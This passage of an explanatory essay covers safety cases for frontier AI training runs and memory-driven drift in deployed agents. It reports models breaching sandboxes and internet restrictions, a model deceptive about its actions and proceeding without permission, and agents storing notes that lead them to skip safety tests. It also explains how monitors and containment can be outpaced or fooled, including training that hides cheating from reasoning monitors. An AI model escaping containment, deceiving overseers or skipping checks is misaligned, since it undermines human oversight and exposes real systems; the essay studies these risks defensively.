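4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

A training task is an exercise, but a command that escaped the sandbox could affect somebody's real system. Suppose a training run includes a million attempts at tasks, the model tries to get around its restrictions in one of every 10,000 attempts, and the sandbox stops 99% of those tries. The company should expect 100 tries and one escape before anybody evaluates the finished model.

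These rates can also change during the run. Suppose the model starts out using a forbidden shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, the shortcut earns a high score, and each round of updates doubles the odds that the model uses it. After ten rounds, the model takes the shortcut in about half of its attempts. A test of 100 tasks at the start would have had a 90% chance of missing the shortcut. Evidence that was sound for θ(0) would no longer be valid for θ(10).

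### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then said its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattack capability in the company's own framework.

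In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions. Days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

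The two September decisions concerned different models and different questions. OpenAI judged that a finished version of GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough for users, so the model failed something like an ordinary release test. The training pause concerned models that nobody was about to release, where the danger was in training them further.

### What a training run has to show

The idea of a safety case for training predates these incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. Company policies mostly tied safeguards to release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It also required safeguards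 during development, but only for models with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to such harm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for moving the decision earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, and concedes that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

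The most detailed account of the guidelines is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three technical safeguards:

- Alignment training, which makes harmful behaviour less likely in the first place. Developers review the training tasks and adjust the graders so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating.
- Containment, which limits what the model can reach. Developers secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses.
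- Monitoring, which detects bad behaviour during the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

| | Evaluation of a finished model | Safety case for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Versions to cover | The one proposed for release | Every version the run passes through |
| Main concern | What the model will do for its users | What the model might do while it practises |
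| Main protection | The model's own behaviour, with limits on its use | Containment and monitoring |
| When the decision is made | Before release | Before the run starts or continues, and again if a new problem undermines the case |

Protections differ between stages because a developer cannot rely on good behaviour that training has not produced yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) therefore describes relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access.

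The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A sound safety case for training would therefore not settle whether to release the model.

### Testing the container with the thing it contains

One recommended test is to have a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, attack the sandbox under controlled conditions. This is much better than relying on human attackers alone, since the model may have skills they lack. But the sandbox must also contain later checkpoints, which this test doesn't cover. The X-62A's gate avoided this problem because its bound did not depend on the controller, whereas a sandbox comes with no proof that it will hold regardless of the model inside it. A cautious company could set a limit in advance, for example by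 pausing the run whenever the model's score on hacking exercises rose well above that of the last checkpoint tested against the sandbox.

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often this happens and set thresholds that would block a run.

Monitoring can leave time for an agent to keep acting before anyone intervenes. The system that OpenAI described in August was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. An agent that takes one action every two seconds can take 1,800 actions in that hour. This kind of monitoring limits how long an incident lasts, but containment still has to hold until the activity is paused.

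A monitor that catches nearly every violation will also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million attempts contain a real violation, and the monitor flags 99 of these along with 0.1% of the harmless attempts. Staff would get about 1,100 alerts, and only about one in 11 would be real. Over a ten-day run, they would get four to five alerts an hour. OpenAI reduces the load by having automated investigators examine flagged activity before anyone is paged. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

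### Why the grader should not read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see this reasoning, even though a plan to cheat would be easiest to spot there.

Suppose the model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. If the grader reads the reasoning and penalises those 80, the other 20 keep their high scores, so training favours cheating without mentioning it. The monitor's count could fall from 80 to almost nothing while the cheating continued. If the grader sees only the actions and results, training is less likely to teach the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning, and the monitor remains useful.

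As with the X-15-3's gain changer, the developer has to show that learning does not wear down the evidence needed to stop it.

### Who can stop a run

Under the guidelines, somebody from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research responsible for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto it. Leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

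These are useful checks, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company that wants the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. In the same post, thezvi objects that the guidelines do not count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard prevented it. That seems a serious omission, because in the earlier example, counting blocked attempts would give the company 100 events to learn from instead of one. thezvi also doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because the danger may be something that nobody listed.

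*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by researchers from older safety fields, calls for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases in light of their history in safety-critical industries. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports blunter criticism from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October after more than three years there. He believes the AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineering or aviation, and tend to fix problems only once they appear.

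### Developments since October

In its November post, OpenAI says it already does some of this. It reports that it has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and trains frontier models without live internet access.

Outsiders are also getting a look at training. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

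- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim is about the learning loop, and testing the finished model cannot settle it. To check it, assessors need the training data, the checkpoints and a record of what engineers changed during the run, and Apollo is to have access to much of this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi considers the four a good choice but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

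OpenAI has also proposed that competing companies adopt common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before training models beyond each one. The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a company would pass the check.

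### An agent that changes around a frozen model

Suppose training ends, the model passes its release test, and nobody touches the weights again. An agent built on it can still learn. Its θ has four parts:

θ = (W, M, T, I)

W stands for the model's weights, M for its stored memories, T for its tools and I for its written instructions. Before each task, the agent's software searches M for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input along with the instructions. Afterwards the agent may write a new note, save a program that worked, or revise a procedure. W stays constant throughout, but the model chooses its actions based on its whole input, so a new note can change the next action much as new weights would.

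Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and has been told to run all the safety tests before each change. One day the tests are broken for an unrelated reason, and a manager tells the agent to make a repair without running them. The agent stores an accurate note that skipping the tests got the repair accepted quickly. If its memory system later retrieves the note for an ordinary repair, the agent may skip the tests again, succeed, and store a second note like the first.

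A minority of such notes can influence most of the work. Suppose 5 of 20 notes recommend skipping the tests, and the software retrieves three notes at random for each task. The chance that at least one of the three recommends skipping is

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18) ≈ 60%.

An agent's saved tools can cause problems even if its apparent attitude has not changed. For example, a program that makes a folder readable by everyone may be harmless on test data, but it leaks customer records if the agent reuses it on them.

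### Improvement and misevolution

Developers add memory to agents because it improves their performance. In 2023 Noah Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its failed attempts and reads them before trying again. It solved 91% of a standard set of programming exercises without any change to its weights, compared with 80% for the language model GPT-4. Some of that gain presumably came from having several attempts. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves working programs in a library and builds later ones from them. When its developers removed the library, its progress levelled off in the later stages.

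The same process can make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by interacting with their environment, and used the term "misevolution" for cases where this self-improvement leads to undesirable or harmful results. They found that safety alignment deteriorated after agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools.

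The problem affected even agents built on the strongest models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For certification, this means that a good result for the underlying model does not carry over to the agent after months of use. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it causes harm today. Shao and colleagues describe it as the first systematic study of the subject and discuss possible mitigations as a starting point for further research.

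Both effects probably arise because an agent keeps what helped it complete tasks, and a note about completing a task quickly may leave out the reason for a precaution. Measured task success would then rise while safety fell, just as customer satisfaction rose for the car with the shrinking brake trigger.

### What the certificate should name

An agent's instructions, tools and permissions determine much of what its weights can do, and they can change in minutes. A certificate that lists only the weights therefore doesn't cover the agent in use. An authority should at least list the instructions, tools and permissions as well, and treat any change to them as an update.

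Memory is harder to include. The test from the first section was whether the evidence covers every value that the changing quantity can take. A note that a user prefers metric units could pass, because engineers can check that either choice of units is safe, but a free-text note about when to skip a precaution cannot. Real notes do not come from a fixed list, but even if there were only 1,000 possible notes and the agent retrieved three for each task, engineers would have about 166 million combinations to check.

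A certificate for a snapshot of the whole memory would be precise, but the next task could make it out of date. With 10,000 users, there might also be 10,000 different memories. It is probably more practical for the certificate to name the exact weights, instructions, tools and permissions, and to set rules for what may enter the memory, how the software retrieves it, and what test the agent must pass as the memory grows. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the updates may arrive every few minutes.

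### Controlling what an agent remembers

Versioning comes first, because the other controls depend on it. Each note would record when the agent wrote it, during which task, and from what source. Investigators could then rebuild the agent as it was at the time of an incident and see which notes it had read. Zheng and colleagues want a similar record of provenance and uncertainty for information that passes from learned components to the rest of a system. OpenAI's training guidelines call for unalterable records of agents' activity, kept for instance in write-once storage. These engineering arguments are sound, but they include no measurements showing that versioned memory prevents harm. Permanent records may also conflict with a user's request to delete personal information.

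Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, is complicated when an error may have affected later work. Suppose an agent writes a bad note on day 10 and engineers find it on day 30. By then the agent has written 200 more notes, 30 of them during tasks for which it had read the bad one. Restoring the memory from day 9 would discard all 200. Deleting only the bad note would leave the 30 it may have influenced. With good records, engineers could remove those 30 as well and keep the other 170. Model developers face the same problem when a misaligned model has graded or generated data for other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines ask for a way to identify all such uses, so that developers can remove the effects. Rollback does not undo actions the agent has already taken outside the system, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's file.

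Repeated evaluation has better practical support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. This case involved long tasks rather than stored memories, but the weakness in testing is similar, because a short test of a fresh agent misses what develops over time.

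For an agent with memory, engineers could run a fixed set of tests with the memory empty and again with it full. Suppose the set contains 300 requests that the agent should refuse. If it wrongly accepts 3 with an empty memory and 20 with a full one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it accepts only 6 with a full memory, the difference could easily be due to chance. Engineers should run the tests on a copy of the agent and delete the copy's notes afterwards, or the agent may remember the test. As with medical devices, they should also compare each month's agent with the original, to avoid bio-creep, in which small declines add up unnoticed because each version is compared only with the one before.

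Limits on what an agent can store would act before any harm occurs. A developer could let the agent store facts about its work but keep permissions and safety rules in instructions that it cannot edit. The developer could also require a security review before the agent reuses saved programs. Notes from web pages, which an outsider might have planted, could expire or stay separate from notes that came from the user. A runtime gate could still block dangerous actions if a bad note got through.

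The findings on misevolution suggest that such limits could help, because the limits would block the routes by which memories and tools did damage. The findings do not show how much each limit would improve safety or reduce performance. A ban on storing procedures, for example, might remove the notes that make an agent better at its job. To measure both effects, a developer could give the same tasks to three copies of an agent, with no memory, restricted memory and unrestricted memory, and compare how many tasks each completes and how often it breaks a safety rule.
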